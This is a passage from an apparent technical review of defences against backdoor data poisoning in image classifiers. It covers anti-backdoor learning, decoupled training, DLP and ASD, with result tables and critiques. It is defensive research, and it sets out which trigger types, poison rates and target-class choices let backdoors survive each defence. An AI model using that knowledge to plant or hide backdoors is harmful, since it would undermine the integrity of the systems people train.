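with b set to 0.5. Against BadNets, Trojan, Blend and the input-aware attack, the finished defence performed about as well as before, with slightly higher attack success on Blend and the input-aware attack. That is to be expected, because for a single sample the two formulas have the same gradient: downhill above the threshold and uphill below it. Any real difference would have to come from the implementation, for example from applying the flooding formula to the average loss of a batch.

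Li and colleagues tried label smoothing as another substitute. It trains the model towards a probability of, say, 80% for the given label instead of 100%, which also curbs overconfidence. They used smoothing values of 0.2 and 0.4 and isolated the samples on which the model was most confident. The defence was much weaker against the input-aware attack, Trojan and Blend. They suspect that the model ended up similarly confident on clean and poisoned samples. Smoothing gives every sample the same target, so a clean picture that the model has learned well can reach the same confidence as a poisoned one.

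Isolation is cheap. On CIFAR-10 it took about 230 seconds, less than a tenth of the time for standard training.

### Why a tenth of the poison can suffice

In the last 20 epochs, ABL minimises

average loss on the remaining samples − average loss on the isolated samples.

Li and colleagues call this global gradient ascent, because no threshold limits how high the loss on the isolated samples may go. They argue that it works with so few samples because the backdoor ties one trigger to one class. The model uses the same rule for every sample with the trigger, so breaking that link on some samples also breaks it on the rest.

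The formula also gives the isolated samples much more weight than the rest. In the CIFAR-10 example, it averages the loss over 49,500 images and separately over the 500 isolated ones, so each isolated image counts 99 times as much as any other. The 4,500 poisoned images among the 49,500 still train the model to learn the backdoor, but they make up only 9% of that average, while the isolated images make up all of the other. If the poisoned images have gradients of about the same size, the training signal to forget the trigger is about 11 times as strong as the signal to remember it.

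Gradient ascent also gets stronger as it works and has no natural stopping point, because the push on an isolated sample grows from 0.01 towards 1 as the model becomes less sure of the target label. The learning rate in this stage is 0.0001, a thousandth of the initial rate on CIFAR-10, which presumably limits the damage.

When more of the training set is poisoned, the 500 isolated images must counteract more poisoned images. Li and colleagues kept the isolation rate at 1% and raised the poison rate on CIFAR-10 to 50% and 70%. The second column below is calculated in the same way as above.

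| Poison rate | Push to forget relative to push to remember | BadNets | Trojan | Blend | Input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 to 1 | 3.04% | 3.81% | 16.23% | 18.46% |
| 50% | 2 to 1 | 4.98% | 16.11% | 27.28% | 25.74% |
| 70% | 1.4 to 1 | 5.02% | 29.29% | 62.28% | 69.36% |

The last four columns give the attack success rate after ABL. When 70% of the data are poisoned, the defence fails against Blend and the input-aware attack and weakens against Trojan, but it still works against BadNets. The shrinking ratio fits the general trend but doesn't explain why the attacks differ so much. Li and colleagues conclude that ABL can handle 50% poison from all four attacks, and add that nobody should train on data that are 70% poisoned. The first claim is generous to ABL, since at 50% the model still gave more than a quarter of triggered pictures the target label for two of the attacks.

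### Dropping or relabelling the samples instead

A defender who has isolated suspicious samples could delete them or correct their labels. Li and colleagues compared such treatments on CIFAR-10 against the BadNets attack at a poison rate of 10%. Without a defence, the attack succeeded every time.

| Treatment | Attack success, 20% isolated | Attack success, 1% isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the samples, retrain from scratch | 11.21% | 100% |
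| Drop the samples, continue training all layers | 99.12% | 100% |
| Drop the samples, continue training the last layer | 22.33% | 100% |
| Relabel with a model trained on the rest | 21.26% | 100% |
| Shuffle the labels among the samples | 30.23% | 99.98% |
| Replace the labels with random ones | 75.12% | 99.92% |
| Add noise to the pixels | 57.54% | 100% |
| Gradient ascent (ABL) | 3.04% | 3.04% |

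At an isolation rate of 1%, every method except gradient ascent fails, mostly because too many poisoned images remain in the training set. Dropping 500 poisoned images leaves 4,500, or 9% of the remaining data, which is far more than BadNets needs. Relabelling fails because the model that supplies the new labels was trained on those 4,500 images, so it has the backdoor and gives the isolated images the target label again. Shuffling the labels within the isolated group changes nothing if all 500 images are poisoned, because they all have the same label. Random labels break the link between the trigger and the target label in only 500 images, and the other 4,500 still reinforce it.

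At an isolation rate of 20%, the isolated group is large enough to hold all 5,000 poisoned images, and several treatments become useful. Retraining from scratch was the best of the alternatives, with a clean accuracy of 86.02%. Continuing to train all layers still barely weakened the backdoor. The remaining data may contain little or no poison, but training on clean images without the trigger does little to change how the model responds to it. Training only the last layer weakened the backdoor more but lowered clean accuracy to 77.65%.

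For the comparison at 20% isolation, Li and colleagues apparently reused the gradient ascent run with 1% isolation. Gradient ascent has 3.04% attack success and 86.11% clean accuracy in both tests, the same figures as in the main result at 1%. With 20% isolation, ABL would have raised the loss on at least 5,000 clean images, which would probably have lowered its accuracy. The evidence therefore supports gradient ascent when the isolated group is small and pure, but it does not establish that gradient ascent beats retraining when a defender has isolated nearly all the poison along with many clean samples.

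### Results on ten attacks

With 10% of the training data poisoned and 1% isolated, ABL reduced the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 97.73% to 7.69%. On traffic signs and the ImageNet subset, where fewer attacks were tested, ABL reduced the averages to 7.27% and 6.00%. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results next to how fast the loss on poisoned samples fell in ordinary training.

| Attack | Poisoned loss almost zero after two epochs | Attack success after ABL | Clean accuracy after ABL |
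|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Yes | 3.04% | 86.11% |
| Trojan | Yes | 3.81% | 87.46% |
| Blend | Yes | 16.23% | 84.06% |
| Input-aware | Yes | 18.46% | 85.34% |
| Label-consistent | Yes | 0% | 89.03% |
| DFST | Yes | 5.33% | 79.78% |
| SIG | No | 0.09% | 88.27% |
| Feature collision | No | 0.08% | 82.36% |
| Latent backdoor | No | 0.06% | 80.52% |
| Composite backdoor (CBA) | No curve published | 29.81% | 84.66% |

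The composite backdoor attack, which builds its trigger by mixing ordinary features that already occur in the data, was the hardest for ABL to defend against. Blend was difficult on all three data sets, and after ABL it still succeeded 24.59% of the time on traffic signs and 21.42% of the time on the ImageNet subset.

Li and colleagues suggest that Blend and SIG are harder to isolate and unlearn because their patterns merge with the background and resemble things in clean images. That may be true of Blend, but ABL cut SIG's success rate to 0.09% on CIFAR-10 and 0.18% on the ImageNet subset, so the explanation does not fit SIG.

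How fast the model fits an attack does not explain the differences either. Among the nine attacks with published loss curves, ABL almost completely removed the three whose loss fell most slowly. It was least effective against Blend and the input-aware attack, which the model fitted quickly. This counts against the claim that stronger, faster attacks are easier to defend against. A likely reason is that at a poison rate of 10%, even a slow attack supplies 500 samples that the model fits early, so isolation rarely limits the defense. The attacks differ in how well unlearning on those 500 samples carries over to new pictures. It may carry over poorly for the input-aware attack because every picture has its own pattern.

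A separate experiment supports this reading for Blend. Li and colleagues took an already trained backdoored model and 500 clean images, and used Neural Cleanse to reconstruct likely triggers from the model. Gradient ascent on the reconstructed triggers reduced Blend's success rate to 1.17%, compared with 16.23% for full ABL. The settings differ, since ABL normally has no clean images, but the result shows that gradient ascent can remove this backdoor when it has suitable samples.

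Three older defences, which use some clean data to repair a model after training, left average attack success rates of 20.40%, 24.38% and 75.07% on CIFAR-10. The best of them, neural attention distillation, trains the model to match the internal activity of a partly repaired copy. It did better than ABL against the Blend attack, leaving a success rate of 4.56%.

On CIFAR-10, ABL's clean accuracy averaged 84.76%, more than four points below the 89.12% average for training on clean data, though Li and colleagues describe the two as nearly the same. ABL beat the undefended poisoned models, which averaged 83.55%. However, ABL used augmentation for 60 epochs and the undefended models used none, so some of that advantage probably didn't come from removing backdoors.

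### Choosing how much to isolate

Li and colleagues varied the isolation rate on CIFAR-10 from 1% to 20%. Higher rates brought more poisoned samples into the unlearning stage, which lowered the attack success rate. They also brought in more clean samples, which lowered clean accuracy. Rates below 5% worked reasonably well against six attacks.

The poison rate limits how many images a defender can safely isolate. With 5,000 poisoned images, a perfect ranking lets the defender isolate up to 10% of CIFAR-10 without including a clean one. With 50 poisoned images, isolating even 1% means that at least 450 of the 500 isolated images are clean. Since the defender does not know the poison rate, a low isolation rate is the cautious choice, although ABL also worked in the one test where the poison rate and isolation rate were both 1%.

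The timing of isolation matters less. Li and colleagues tried isolating at epochs 10, 20, 30 and 40 with four attacks. As isolation moved later, the success rate of BadNets after the defence rose from 1.12% to 4.05%. The input-aware attack's success rate was highest with isolation at epoch 10 (25.33%) and lowest at epoch 20 (18.46%). Li and colleagues attribute this flexibility in timing to the threshold.

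### What happens when the isolated samples are clean

ABL isolates 1% of the training data even if none of it is poisoned. In that case, the isolated samples are the clean images that the model fits most easily, and ABL spends the last 20 epochs training the model to misclassify them. Researchers disagree about how much this harms the model.

Li and colleagues reported that clean accuracy fell slightly when they ran ABL on completely clean data, from 89.12% to 88.41% on CIFAR-10, from 97.87% to 96.41% on traffic signs and from 89.93% to 88.31% on the ImageNet subset.

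*TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) examines how benchmarks measure the accuracy a model loses when a defence is applied. Benchmarks usually compare a poisoned model's clean accuracy before and after the defence and attribute the whole drop to removing the backdoor. But the drop also includes any accuracy that a model with no backdoor would lose under the same defence. To measure this part, Xu and colleagues trained a twin of each poisoned model with the same recipe, schedule and random seed but almost no poison, and ran the same defence on it. They call the twin's loss of accuracy the tare, after the weight of an empty container that a scale subtracts.

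reported cost = accuracy of the poisoned model before the defence − accuracy after it

tare = accuracy of the twin before the defence − accuracy after it

The experiments used PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with the software from BackdoorBench, the comparison by Wu and colleagues. The software does not accept a poison rate of zero, so most twins contained ten poisoned images. Xu and colleagues counted a twin as a valid control only if the attack succeeded on it less than 5% of the time. The table shows how much ABL reduced clean accuracy on average, in percentage points. The poisoned models in the table had a poison rate of 10%.

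| Attack | Reported cost | Tare |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 9.39 | 33.20 |
| Blend | 20.31 | 27.83 |
| WaNet | 20.72 | 27.77 |
| Refool (adds a reflection to the picture) | 39.14 | 35.91 |

For BadNets, ABL lowered the twins' accuracy from 93.71% to about 60.5%, while the other seven defences lowered it by between 0.13 and 5.70 points. Across seven attacks, ABL lowered accuracy by more than 20 points in 41 of the 50 valid twins, a drop that Xu and colleagues count as destroying the model. They attribute this to ABL unlearning clean data when there are no poisoned samples to isolate.

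The large reported drops in clean accuracy for the other three attacks suggest that clean samples entered the isolated group even when there were many poisoned samples to find. Xu and colleagues did not publish the precision of the isolation step, so this remains a guess. Unlearning poisoned pictures could also have caused the drops by damaging features the model needs to classify clean ones.

Nobody has explained why the two teams' results on clean data differ so much. The teams used different networks, and Xu and colleagues ran the benchmark's version of ABL, whose settings may differ from the original's. The baselines may also matter, because if Li and colleagues trained their undefended clean model without augmentation, as they did their poisoned ones, the benefit of augmentation in ABL's middle stage could have hidden part of the damage from unlearning. The 33-point loss is therefore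 best treated as a result for one widely used implementation. It is still a serious warning, because a defender who downloads the benchmark will get that implementation.

The tare is useful because most defenders do not know whether their data are poisoned. If the probability of poisoning is q, Xu and colleagues calculate the expected cost of a defence as

(1 − q) × tare + q × reported cost.

With ABL's BadNets figures and a 10% chance of poisoning, this comes to 0.9 × 33.2 + 0.1 × 9.39, or about 31 points. A benchmark that tests only poisoned models would show 9.39 points.

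A defence's tare is the drop in accuracy it causes in a clean model. Subtracting the tare from the drop in a backdoored model isolates the effect of removing the backdoor only if the defence does the same thing to both models. ABL follows the same instructions on both, but it unlearns the trigger in the backdoored model and ordinary pictures in the clean one. For ABL on BadNets, the subtraction gives −23.8 points, which would mean that removing a backdoor makes a model far more accurate. Xu and colleagues therefore list ABL's results as a record of failure and leave them out of their averages.

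Xu and colleagues' main finding is that a defence that includes further training can appear to improve a model's accuracy because the undefended model was poorly trained. For three of BackdoorBench's sixteen attacks (WaNet, the input-aware attack and BPP), the settings schedule the first cut in the learning rate for epoch 100 of a 100-epoch run, so the cut never happens and the models remain less accurate than they should be. Xu and colleagues ran three such defences on models that differed only in this setting. With WaNet, correcting the schedule turned an average gain of 1.84 points into a loss of 0.78. With BadNets, introducing the faulty schedule turned a loss of 0.50 points into a gain of 2.08.

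Defences that train a new model from scratch can also benefit when papers compare them with these under-trained models. Xu and colleagues give the example of PDB, a training-time defence. For one type of network on Tiny ImageNet, its average accuracy was higher than with no defence only because of the results for the WaNet and BPP attacks. They did not rerun that case, so they show only a correlation with the training schedule.

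### Gradient ascent after ABL

Zhao and Wressnegger use ABL's local gradient ascent to train a separate model that learns the backdoor and little else. Other researchers have kept ABL's unlearning step and looked for ways to control it.

*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) tested gradient ascent on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Gradient ascent removed even backdoors designed to resist removal when the defender had real triggered examples. It was also unstable, because training for longer damaged the model and the result depended heavily on when training stopped. When the defender had only reconstructions of the triggers, gradient ascent often removed the backdoor but substantially reduced accuracy on clean inputs.

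One remedy is to take small steps and check the model often. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) applies gradient ascent to models that summarise text, after a separate detector has found the poison. It uses a tenth of the usual learning rate and at most 50 steps. Every ten steps it tests the model on 500 clean samples, and if the quality score has fallen below 95% of its original value, it restores the previous version. Summary quality fell by less than 0.006 on the ROUGE-1 scale, which measures word overlap with a reference summary from 0 to 1. The check would also have caught most of the destroyed twins in the experiments of Xu and colleagues, but it requires clean data, which ABL does not need.

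Stopping gradient ascent in time leaves another problem. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) argues that the method may shift a trigger's effect instead of removing it. Raising the loss for the target label makes the other labels more likely, but it does not teach the model to ignore the trigger. The model may stop classifying a truck with the patch as a "bird" and classify it as a "horse" instead.

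Some of ABL's best results are consistent with this. For four attacks on CIFAR-10, the success rate after the defence was below 0.1%, whereas a model without a backdoor typically mistakes about 1% of other pictures for the target class. The unlearned models may have learned to avoid the target label whenever they detect the trigger. The attack success rate can't show whether this happened, because a triggered truck classified as a horse counts as a success for the defence. Checking would require the share of triggered pictures that receive their true label, but Li and colleagues report only attack success and accuracy on ordinary pictures.

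## Decoupled training, where low loss marks a clean sample

In ordinary training, the samples with the lowest loss early on are the most likely to be poisoned. Huang, Li and colleagues developed decoupling-based backdoor defence (DBD) in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*. DBD also sorts the training set by loss, but it treats the half with the lowest loss as clean and the rest as suspect.

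Both rules can be right because they apply to different models. In ordinary training, a network learns its features and its classifier together from labelled images, so it can learn to detect the trigger and associate it with the target label. DBD first trains the network to extract features without any labels, then uses the labels to train only a simple classifier on those features.

The rule that low loss marks a clean sample is older than DBD. Shen and Sanghavi used it with ordinary training, on data in which 0.5% of the samples were poisoned. They trained four times with early stopping, each time keeping the 98% of samples with the lowest loss, and then trained once to the end. In four runs on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate fell from 96–98% to at most 1.3%, and clean accuracy changed by at most about half a percentage point. Without early stopping, the method performed poorly. DBD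 changes how the model learns its features, which is meant to make the rule hold at higher poison rates too.

### The argument for decoupling

The case for DBD against a dirty-label attack has four steps.

1. A network that learns features without labels has nothing that ties the trigger to the target label.
2. It therefore represents a truck with a patch much like any other truck, because the rest of the picture still shows a truck.
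3. A simple classifier on these features gives similar pictures similar answers, so it classifies the patched truck as a truck.
4. The label "bird" then looks like a labelling mistake, and the sample's loss is high.

Huang and colleagues support the first two steps with maps of the features. They poisoned CIFAR-10 with BadNets and with the label-consistent attack, trained one network with labels and one without, and plotted the features with t-SNE, a method that places similar representations near each other. With labels, the poisoned samples formed a separate cluster. Without labels, they appeared among the images of their true class. The maps cover only two attacks, and t-SNE can distort distances, so they illustrate the argument more than they prove it.

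The fourth step works only if the poisoned sample has a wrong label. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) therefore groups DBD with methods that can handle changed labels but fail against clean-label attacks, although DBD stopped one clean-label attack in its own tests.

### Learning features without labels

DBD begins with self-supervised learning, in which the training signal comes from the pictures themselves. Its default method, SimCLR, makes two randomly altered copies of each picture and trains the network to represent the two copies similarly. It also pushes apart the representations of different pictures. For two copies i and j of the same picture, the loss is

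loss = −ln [ exp(sim(i, j)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(i, k)/τ) ],

where sim is the cosine similarity of two representations, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over every copy k in the batch except i itself.

The alterations are strong: random crops resized to the original size, flips, colour changes and blur. Huang and colleagues argue that these alterations damage the trigger so badly that the network cannot learn it. Their argument is plausible for a small patch in a corner but less so for a Blend pattern, which no crop can remove.

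A trigger that survives in both copies of a picture helps the network match them. With batches of 512 pictures and a poison rate of 5%, each batch has about 26 poisoned pictures, or about 51 poisoned copies out of 1,024. A network that could detect only the trigger would narrow the search for a poisoned copy's partner from 1,023 candidates to about 50. *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) gives a similar explanation for its finding that label-free training can learn a trigger pasted onto pictures of one category. Removing the labels removes the link to the target label, but the features may still respond to the trigger.

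DBD trains the entire feature extractor in this way for 100 epochs, which takes a lot of compute. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) points out that training the entire extractor also limits the method's use by defenders who start from a pretrained network.

### Symmetric cross-entropy

DBD then freezes the features and trains the final layer for ten epochs on all samples with their given labels. It uses symmetric cross-entropy, a loss that Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*, designed for data with wrong labels:

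symmetric cross-entropy = α × [−Σ q(k) ln p(k)] + β × [−Σ p(k) ln q(k)].

The term weighted by α is ordinary cross-entropy, with p and q defined as before, and it treats the label as the truth. The term weighted by β is reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of p and q because the model's prediction may be closer to the truth than a wrong label is. DBD sets α to 0.1 and β to 1.

The logarithm of 0 is undefined, so Wang and colleagues replace it with a negative constant. Writing that constant as −C reduces reverse cross-entropy to

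C × (1 − p(given label)).

Reverse cross-entropy never exceeds C, whereas ordinary cross-entropy grows without limit as the given label's probability p approaches zero. More importantly, the two losses act most strongly on different samples. Cross-entropy raises the given label's score with strength 1 − p, and reverse cross-entropy raises it with strength C × p × (1 − p). The table uses DBD's weights and C = 11.5, which Zhao and Wressnegger give.

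| Probability of the given label | Push with cross-entropy | Push with symmetric cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.13 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.93 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.05 |

Suppose that 250 of CIFAR-10's 5,000 trucks have the patch and the label "bird". At the start, the classifier gives every sample's label a probability of about 0.1. If the features don't capture the patch, the 4,750 clean trucks outweigh the 250 poisoned ones, and the probability of "bird" for the poisoned trucks falls towards 0.01. With ordinary cross-entropy, each poisoned truck would then produce almost the largest gradient a sample can. With symmetric cross-entropy, its gradient is only about a fourteenth of that of a sample at 0.5, so the classifier mostly doesn't fit it and its loss stays high.

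If the features reveal the patch, the probability of "bird" rises above 0.1, and symmetric cross-entropy speeds up the learning of the backdoor.

Wang and colleagues prove that reverse cross-entropy tolerates random wrong labels. The loss on a sample, summed over all K possible labels, is always C × (K − 1), whatever the model predicts. Labels that are wrong at random therefore add the same amount to every classifier's average loss, and the best classifier stays the best as long as fewer than 1 − 1/K of the labels are wrong, which is 90% for ten classes. They also prove a version for errors that depend on the class, but neither version covers wrong labels that the model can predict from a mark in the picture, such as a trigger. Reverse cross-entropy can therefore protect DBD in this way only if DBD's features hide the trigger.

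Huang and colleagues plotted the losses for BadNets at a 20% poison rate and found a much wider gap between clean and poisoned samples with symmetric cross-entropy than with standard cross-entropy. The benefit must come from training with symmetric cross-entropy, not from sorting samples by it. For any one model, both losses rise as the probability of the given label falls, so they rank the samples in the same order.

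### Keeping half of the labels

After sorting, DBD puts the 50% of samples with the lowest loss in the clean pool and removes the labels from the rest, the suspect pool. It then fine-tunes the whole network with MixMatch, a semi-supervised method that uses both labelled and unlabelled samples. MixMatch uses the model's predictions as labels for the unlabelled pictures and blends pairs of pictures and their labels. It then trains the model to predict the blended labels, with cross-entropy for the labelled part and squared error for the part with predicted labels.

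A poisoned truck image in the suspect pool can even help, because if the model guesses "truck", training on that guess teaches it to ignore the patch. DBD re-sorts the samples after every epoch, for 190 epochs on CIFAR-10, so a sample can move between the pools as the model improves.

The sorting worked well in the original tests on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 poisoned samples. DBD's clean pool of 25,000 contained 8 poisoned samples for BadNets, 6 for Blend and 38 for WaNet, while a random half of the data would contain about 1,250. The sorting would still make a very poor detector, because it also puts about 47% of the clean samples in the suspect pool. This does little harm in DBD, since a clean picture in the suspect pool loses its label but stays in the training set. Anti-backdoor learning would not work with so many false alarms, because it unlearns whatever it isolates.

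A clean pool of 30% still gave fairly high accuracy. Huang and colleagues warn that a very large clean pool may include enough poisoned samples for fine-tuning to recreate the backdoor.

### Results and the contribution of each stage

In all tests by Huang and colleagues, DBD brought the attack success rate below 2%. The table shows results for the dirty-label attacks at a poison rate of 5%, on CIFAR-10 and on a 30-class subset of ImageNet.

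| Data set | Attack | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, DBD | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, DBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 100% | 0.96% | 94.92% | 92.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blend | 98.25% | 1.73% | 94.14% | 92.18% |
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 98.64% | 0.39% | 94.29% | 91.20% |
| ImageNet subset | BadNets | 90.49% | 0.26% | 80.23% | 80.99% |
| ImageNet subset | Blend | 95.57% | 0.16% | 82.07% | 81.63% |
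| ImageNet subset | WaNet | 96.22% | 0.33% | 80.98% | 82.05% |

Attack success rates were at most 0.17% on a set of face photographs. Huang and colleagues state that DBD lowers clean accuracy by less than two points against attacks that change labels, but their CIFAR-10 results show drops of 2.5 points for BadNets and 3.1 for WaNet. DBD also remained effective against BadNets patches of various sizes and positions, and at poison rates of up to 20%.

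To find out which parts matter, they removed or simplified stages on CIFAR-10. The table gives attack success rates.

| Version | BadNets | Blend | WaNet | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBD with features learned from labels | 100% | 99.93% | 98.40% | 98.50% |
| Label-free features, classifier with cross-entropy | 5.20% | 12.19% | 9.48% | 5.87% |
| Label-free features, classifier with symmetric cross-entropy | 5.12% | 6.24% | 7.08% | 5.43% |
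| Full DBD | 0.96% | 1.73% | 0.39% | 0.34% |

Learning features without labels makes by far the largest difference. When the network learns its features from labels, the poisoned samples form their own cluster, and even a simple classifier can link that cluster to the target label. The poisoned samples then presumably have a low loss and enter the clean pool, where they keep their labels.

Symmetric cross-entropy matters less. It halved the attack success rate for Blend and barely changed it for BadNets. Two other losses designed to handle wrong labels also worked in the full method, with attack success rates of at most 1.51%. MoCo-V2 and BYOL, two other ways of learning features without labels, worked too.

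The versions without fine-tuning reached only 80–82% clean accuracy, so some of the remaining 5–12% attack success is probably ordinary mistakes. Fine-tuning raised clean accuracy to 91–92%. Retraining only the final layer on the clean pool also lowered attack success, but it reduced accuracy to 77–79%, which suggests the pictures in the suspect pool are worth keeping.

### Where decoupling failed

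DBD failed to stop some attacks in later tests. In *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023) ran it against five attacks at a poison rate of 5% and measured the following attack success rates.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.8% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Blend | 0.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| WaNet | 0% | 0% | 9.8% |
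| Input-aware | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Refool | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

DBD either works almost perfectly or fails almost completely, except against WaNet on the ImageNet subset, where its performance falls in between. The failures are hard to notice from clean accuracy, which for Blend on the ImageNet subset was 82.3%, about the same as without a defence.

That case also contradicts the original paper, which reported 0.16% for Blend on an ImageNet subset with the same kind of network and the same poison rate. Neither paper explains the difference. The subsets may contain different pictures, and the method's results could also vary between runs because they depend on which samples enter the clean pool.

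Gao and colleagues suggest that DBD fails because it trains the classifier on the whole poisoned data set, with labels, for ten epochs, which could implant the backdoor before any samples are sorted. This can only be part of the explanation, because DBD trains this way against every attack, and the ablation showed little sign of a backdoor at that point for the four attacks it covered. A classifier on frozen features can learn the trigger only if the features represent it, so the ten epochs are probably dangerous only when label-free training has already picked up the trigger, as it might with a pattern that survives cropping.

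Zhao and Wressnegger measured what went into the two pools. They used a poison rate of 10%. If the sorting were no better than chance, each pool would get half of the poisoned samples, and 10% of the clean pool would be poisoned.

| Data set | Attack | Poisoned samples sent to the suspect pool | Poisoned share of the clean pool | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 85.46% | 2.91% | 14.65% |
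| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 85.84% | 2.83% | 15.27% |
| CIFAR-10 | Trojan | 55.58% | 8.88% | 99.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | Input-aware | 42.10% | 11.58% | 83.23% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blend | 41.94% | 11.61% | 99.91% |
| Tiny ImageNet | BadNets | 0.45% | 19.91% | 100% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Blend | 0.38% | 19.92% | 100% |

The sorting was worse than chance for Blend and the input-aware attack on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, more than 99% of the poisoned samples were in the half with the lowest loss. Low loss again marked poisoned samples, as in ordinary training, so DBD trained on nearly all of them with the attacker's labels.

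Zhao and Wressnegger point to poisoned samples that the attacker made from pictures of the target class. Their labels are correct, so their loss stays low. In these experiments the attacker chose pictures from all classes, so about 500 of the 5,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 samples came from the target class. For BadNets, about 730 poisoned samples entered the clean pool, and the target class could account for most of them. For Blend, about 2,900 entered, so most must have had wrong labels. On Tiny ImageNet, only about 50 of the 10,000 poisoned samples came from the target class, far too few to explain the result.

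They also attribute the result to the difficulty of learning the clean task on Tiny ImageNet, which they say mixes the losses of clean and poisoned samples. But mixing alone would put about half of the poison in each pool. The size of the target class may explain the rest. Each class has only 500 pictures, so after a dirty-label attack at a rate of 10%, about 10,450 samples have the target label and about 450 have each other label. A classifier that had learned only how common each label is would have a loss of 2.26 on every poisoned sample and 5.40 on nearly every clean one. It would put the poison in the clean pool without detecting any trigger. On CIFAR-10 at the same rate, this effect is much weaker because the target class is only about twice as large as the others.

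Using reverse cross-entropy alone helped somewhat on CIFAR-10. For Blend, it reduced the poisoned share of the clean pool from 11.61% to 6.64%, but the attack still succeeded 96.83% of the time. For the input-aware attack, the share fell to 4.17% and the success rate to 53.25%. The clean pool has to be very pure because fine-tuning adjusts the whole network, which can learn the trigger from the labelled poisoned samples that remain.

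The poison rate does not obviously explain the disagreement over Blend on CIFAR-10. The other two papers used a rate of 5% and found success rates below 2%, but Huang and colleagues reported that DBD still worked at 20%. Zhao and Wressnegger also describe 1,000 epochs of label-free training instead of 100, and they chose a different target class. With the smaller WideResNet-16-1 network, Blend succeeded only 7.79% of the time, but DBD's clean accuracy averaged 69.26%, compared with 89.64% without a defence.

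### Decoupling with the opposite test

In *DLP*, Ying and Wu also split training into three stages and finish with semi-supervised learning, but they begin with ten epochs of ordinary training on labelled data. In such a model, confidence marks poison. They measure it by the entropy of the prediction,

H = −Σ p(k) log₂ p(k),

which is 3.32 when ten classes are equally likely and about 0.1 when one class has a probability of 99%. The given label does not appear in the formula, so a confident prediction has low entropy even if it contradicts the label.

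DLP treats the 1% of samples with the lowest entropy as poisoned and uses gradient ascent on them for 20 epochs to remove the backdoor. It treats another 1%, those with the highest entropy in each class, as clean. These are the hardest samples for the model, whereas DBD treats the easiest ones as clean. Only DLP's clean samples keep their labels in the last stage, which uses FixMatch, a method that trains the model on its own confident predictions for unlabelled images.

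At a poison rate of 10% on CIFAR-10, five attacks each succeeded at least 99.78% of the time after the initial training. Unlearning cut this to 0.08% or less, but it also reduced clean accuracy, to 45.93% for the Blend attack. After the last stage, clean accuracy was about 92% to 93% and attack success was at most 0.31%. When Ying and Wu left out the unlearning, the backdoor largely survived the semi-supervised training.

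The tested attacks did not include the input-aware attack, so the results do not show whether DLP avoids that failure of DBD. Ying and Wu report that DLP hardly works against attacks with several target labels, because the model does not learn the poisoned samples noticeably sooner than the clean ones.

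## Splitting the data by how far the loss falls

Anti-backdoor learning treats a low early loss as a sign of poison, whereas decoupled training treats a low loss as a sign that a sample is clean. Gao and colleagues' adaptively splitting dataset-based defence (ASD) uses both ideas at different times. For the first 90 epochs, it treats the labels of low-loss samples as correct. After that, it copies the model in every epoch, trains the copy on the whole data set, and treats a steep fall in a sample's loss as a sign of poison.

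### Two pools

Gao and colleagues describe defences that act during training as different ways of dividing the data between two pools. The clean pool holds the samples whose labels the defence treats as reliable, and the suspect pool holds the rest. Defences differ in how they fill the pools at the start, whether they change them later, and what they do with the suspect samples.

| Defence | How it starts the pools | How it updates them | What it does with the suspect pool |
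|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | Trains for 20 epochs and isolates the 1% with the lowest loss | Leaves them fixed | Unlearns it |
| DBD | Trains features without labels, which is slow, then sorts by loss | Sorts again every epoch | Trains on it without labels |
| ASD | Uses a few images known to be clean | Sorts again every epoch | Trains on it without labels |

The scheme suits DBD and ASD better than it suits ABL. Gao and colleagues correctly object that any poisoned samples ABL misses stay in the clean data permanently, but ABL is designed to allow for this and uses unlearning to cancel the effect of those samples. The accuracy that ABL lost in several tests is more consistent with Gao and colleagues' other objection, that unlearning can destroy features the model needs.

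ASD trains its model with MixMatch, as DBD does. The attacker's labels can affect training only if poisoned samples get into the clean pool, so the defence depends on keeping them out. The pool also needs as many clean samples as possible, because their labels provide most of the information about the task.

### From 100 images to half of the data

ASD starts its clean pool with ten seed images per class, or 100 on CIFAR-10, that the defender knows are clean. The pool grows by ten images per class every five epochs. The training program computes the symmetric cross-entropy of every sample and selects those with the lowest loss in each class. The seeds stay in the pool throughout this stage, but any other image can drop out the next time the program ranks the samples. Just before the stage ends at epoch 60, the pool has 120 images per class, or 2.4% of CIFAR-10.

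From epoch 60 to epoch 90, the clean pool is the half of the data set with the lowest loss, regardless of class. On CIFAR-10, the pool jumps from 1,200 images to 25,000.

Low loss marks a clean sample in ASD for much the same reason as in DBD, because the model still recognises the truck behind the patch. DBD has to learn features without labels to make this possible, while ASD uses 100 trusted labels and a slow start.

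In their appendix, Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested whether the change from a quota per class to a single ranking matters. When they used a single ranking from the start, clean accuracy collapsed because the small pool had too few examples of some classes. When they kept the quota in the second stage, BadNets broke the defence at a poison rate of 20%.

The size of the quota may explain the second failure. At that rate, a dirty-label attack adds 10,000 images to the 5,000 real members of the target class. If the quota is half of each class, the target class must supply 7,500 images, so at least 2,500 of them are poisoned however good the ranking is. At a poison rate of 5%, the quota would be 3,750, which the real members could fill.

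### Clean hard samples

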